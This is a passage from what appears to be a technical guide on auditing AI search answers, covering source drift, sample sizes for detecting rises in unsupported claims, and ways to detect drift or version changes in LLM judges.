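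If two source lists have the same length, a similarity of 0.35 means that each shares about 52% of its sources with the other, so a little under half change overnight. Schulte and colleagues take it to mean that about 65% change.

Over longer periods, the sources change further. Martinez reports an audit in which the pages cited by AI Overviews overlapped by 18% across two months, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results. The new sources are not necessarily worse, however. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) repeated 2,000 searches after about three months and found that the ranked lists of top pages had a similarity of only 0.24 to 0.30, but an error limit calibrated on the old results still held with the new ones. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, likewise found that repeated queries often retrieved different sources but produced similarly worded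 answers.

An alert for every changed source list would therefore go off almost constantly. Even an alert on how often a system cites a particular website needs a large sample. In one of Sielinski's samples of 200 questions, Tom's Guide received about 9.5% of SearchGPT's citations and Runner's World about 6%. The 95% confidence intervals, 5.5% to 12.5% and 4% to 8%, overlap, so the lead could be chance. To get an interval no wider than five percentage points, he needed about 40 to 50 questions for Gemini, 100 for Perplexity and at least 150 for SearchGPT. He also warns against ending the sampling as soon as the interval looks narrow enough, because SearchGPT's intervals sometimes widened again as he added questions.

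None of these studies measured how much coverage or support varies between runs. Both could vary less than the source lists, since an answer can be equally well cited with different pages. An operator can measure this variation by running a fixed set of questions ten or more times on an unchanged system and calculating the standard deviation of coverage and support.

The alert threshold determines the number of false alarms. Suppose a dashboard has 20 charts whose values are normally distributed around stable averages. An operator who checks them daily and investigates every value more than two standard deviations from the average will get about 330 false alarms a year. At three standard deviations, there will be about 20.

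Comparing each day only with the day before can miss slow changes. For Gemini's answers about bird feeders, the ranking of websites had an average correlation of 0.87 between consecutive days, but only 0.69 between the first and last day. The operator should therefore also compare each period with a fixed baseline.

### How many answers to audit

Suppose people normally find that 10% of claims are unsupported, and the operator wants to notice if the share rises to 13%. The sample should be large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting such a rise (80% power), with a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If claims are independent, the number needed in each period is

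*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is 0.10 and *p*₂ is 0.13. This gives 7.84 × 0.2031 / 0.0009, or about 1,770 claims. Software such as the Python library in *evalci* (2026) can do the same calculation.

Claims in one answer are not independent, because a bad search can spoil several of them at once. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction from survey sampling, known as the design effect:

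design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the number of claims checked per answer and *ρ* is the correlation between claims in the same answer. The study of AI Overviews on trending searches found an average of roughly 13 claims per answer. With *m* = 13 and an assumed *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 12 = 2.2. The operator then needs about 3,900 claims, or 300 answers, in each period.

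Checking only some of the claims in each answer reduces the number of claims but requires more answers.

| Claims checked per answer | Answers needed | Claims needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,770 | 1,770 |
| 5 | 500 | 2,480 |
| 13 | 300 | 3,900 |

The real correlation could be much higher or lower than 0.1, so the operator should estimate it from the first audit. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that correcting for related questions made standard errors 1.1, 1.9 and 3.0 times as large on three language-model tests. The factor in this example is the square root of 2.2, or about 1.5.

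Crowd workers cost about a dollar per claim by the earlier estimate, so checking 3,900 claims would cost about $3,900 per period. A smaller audit can detect only larger increases. With 100 answers per period, the operator would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to about 15%. Auditing 300 answers on each of five topics would require 1,500 answers, so the operator may want to audit high-risk topics fully and the others less often.

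A verifier can label many more claims, but its errors make a change harder to detect. With the error rates that Agnoli and colleagues measured for HallOumi, a rise from 10% to 13% unsupported would appear as a rise from 30.6% to 32.6%. Detecting this smaller rise takes about 8,400 independent claims, instead of the 1,770 needed without those errors. A verifier can check that many, but the comparison is valid only if its error rates stay the same.

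### When the verifier changes

The judge in Naboulsi's study of invented citations drifted, changing its behavior twice while checking 31,980 citations. The records had no timestamps, so Naboulsi had to divide them into three periods by their order in the output file.

| Period | Citations | Average checking effort | Judged with no checking effort | Judged fabricated | Judged unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
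| Early | 16,500 | 2.03 | 1.6% | 36.9% | 16.7% |
| Degraded | 7,500 | 1.66 | 12.9% | 49.1% | 13.8% |
| Recovered | 7,980 | 2.09 | 1.1% | 49.8% | 7.1% |

The judge's self-reported effort for each citation fell in the second period and recovered in the third, but the share of citations judged fabricated stayed at nearly 50%. An operator who tracked only effort would have concluded that the problem was over.

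The citations themselves had hardly changed, since the mix of models, prompts and question types in each period stayed within 1.3 percentage points of the overall mix. Skipped checks don't explain the rise either, because the share judged fabricated still rose from 37% to 52% among citations with some recorded effort.

Naboulsi had the recovered judge recheck 500 citations, 250 from each of the first two periods, with the same prompts. The number judged fabricated rose from 83 to 111 in the early sample, calculated from his results, but only from 112 to 117 in the degraded sample. The recovered judge was stricter than the early one and about as strict as the degraded one, which matches the trend in the full set. Most of the drift came from citations the judge had first called unverifiable. In the early sample, 29 citations moved from unverifiable to fabricated and only 3 moved the other way.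 Naboulsi could not establish why the drift happened.

Checks by hand were less informative. In a first check of 50 citations, the pipeline agreed with Naboulsi's labels 96% of the time, but calling every citation real would have scored 88%. The sample of 150 mentioned earlier contained more fakes, and there the pipeline scored 72% after weighting, against 55% for calling everything real. Within that sample, it was 86% accurate on 71 citations from the early period and 73% accurate on 30 from the degraded period. The confidence interval for the difference runs from a 5-point improvement to a 30-point decline, so this check could not have confirmed the drift on its own.

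Upgrading a verifier carries a similar risk. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient than its predecessor. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific justification for each. Zhang and Yang recommend auditing about 200 judge calls on a fixed set of examples before switching, to check whether the new version still tells the examples apart, ranks them in the same order, and gives the same average score. Comparing average pass rates is not enough for citation checks, because two verifiers that each pass 80% of claims can disagree on as many as 40% of them.

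To detect unannounced changes to the judge, Li regularly has it rescore a fixed set of human-labeled examples. Because the examples and labels stay the same, a shift in the judge's scores relative to the labels must come from the judge. With 200 examples and one rescored for every five live items, this detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 test runs. With 50 examples and one rescored for every 20 items, it detected the switch in only 4.

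Repeating an ordinary significance test after each new score raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed. Naboulsi had the same problem when he tested whether the drift had affected some prompts more than others. The result was significant partway through the judging (*p* = 0.04) but not at the end (*p* = 0.12).

Li's alternative keeps a running total that starts at 1. Each new score multiplies the total by a factor that averages 1 as long as the judge stays the same, so the total rarely becomes large by chance. When monitoring a single measure for change in one direction, an alarm set to go off when the total reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, however often someone checks it. In Li's tests, this method raised false alarms in about 3% of runs with no change.

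A fixed set of examples can't reveal every problem. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can agree with people less when its cases change. If the bookshop starts selling audiobooks, its verifier may misread the new license terms while still scoring the old examples about returns correctly. The bookshop would find those errors only by labeling new claims from current answers.
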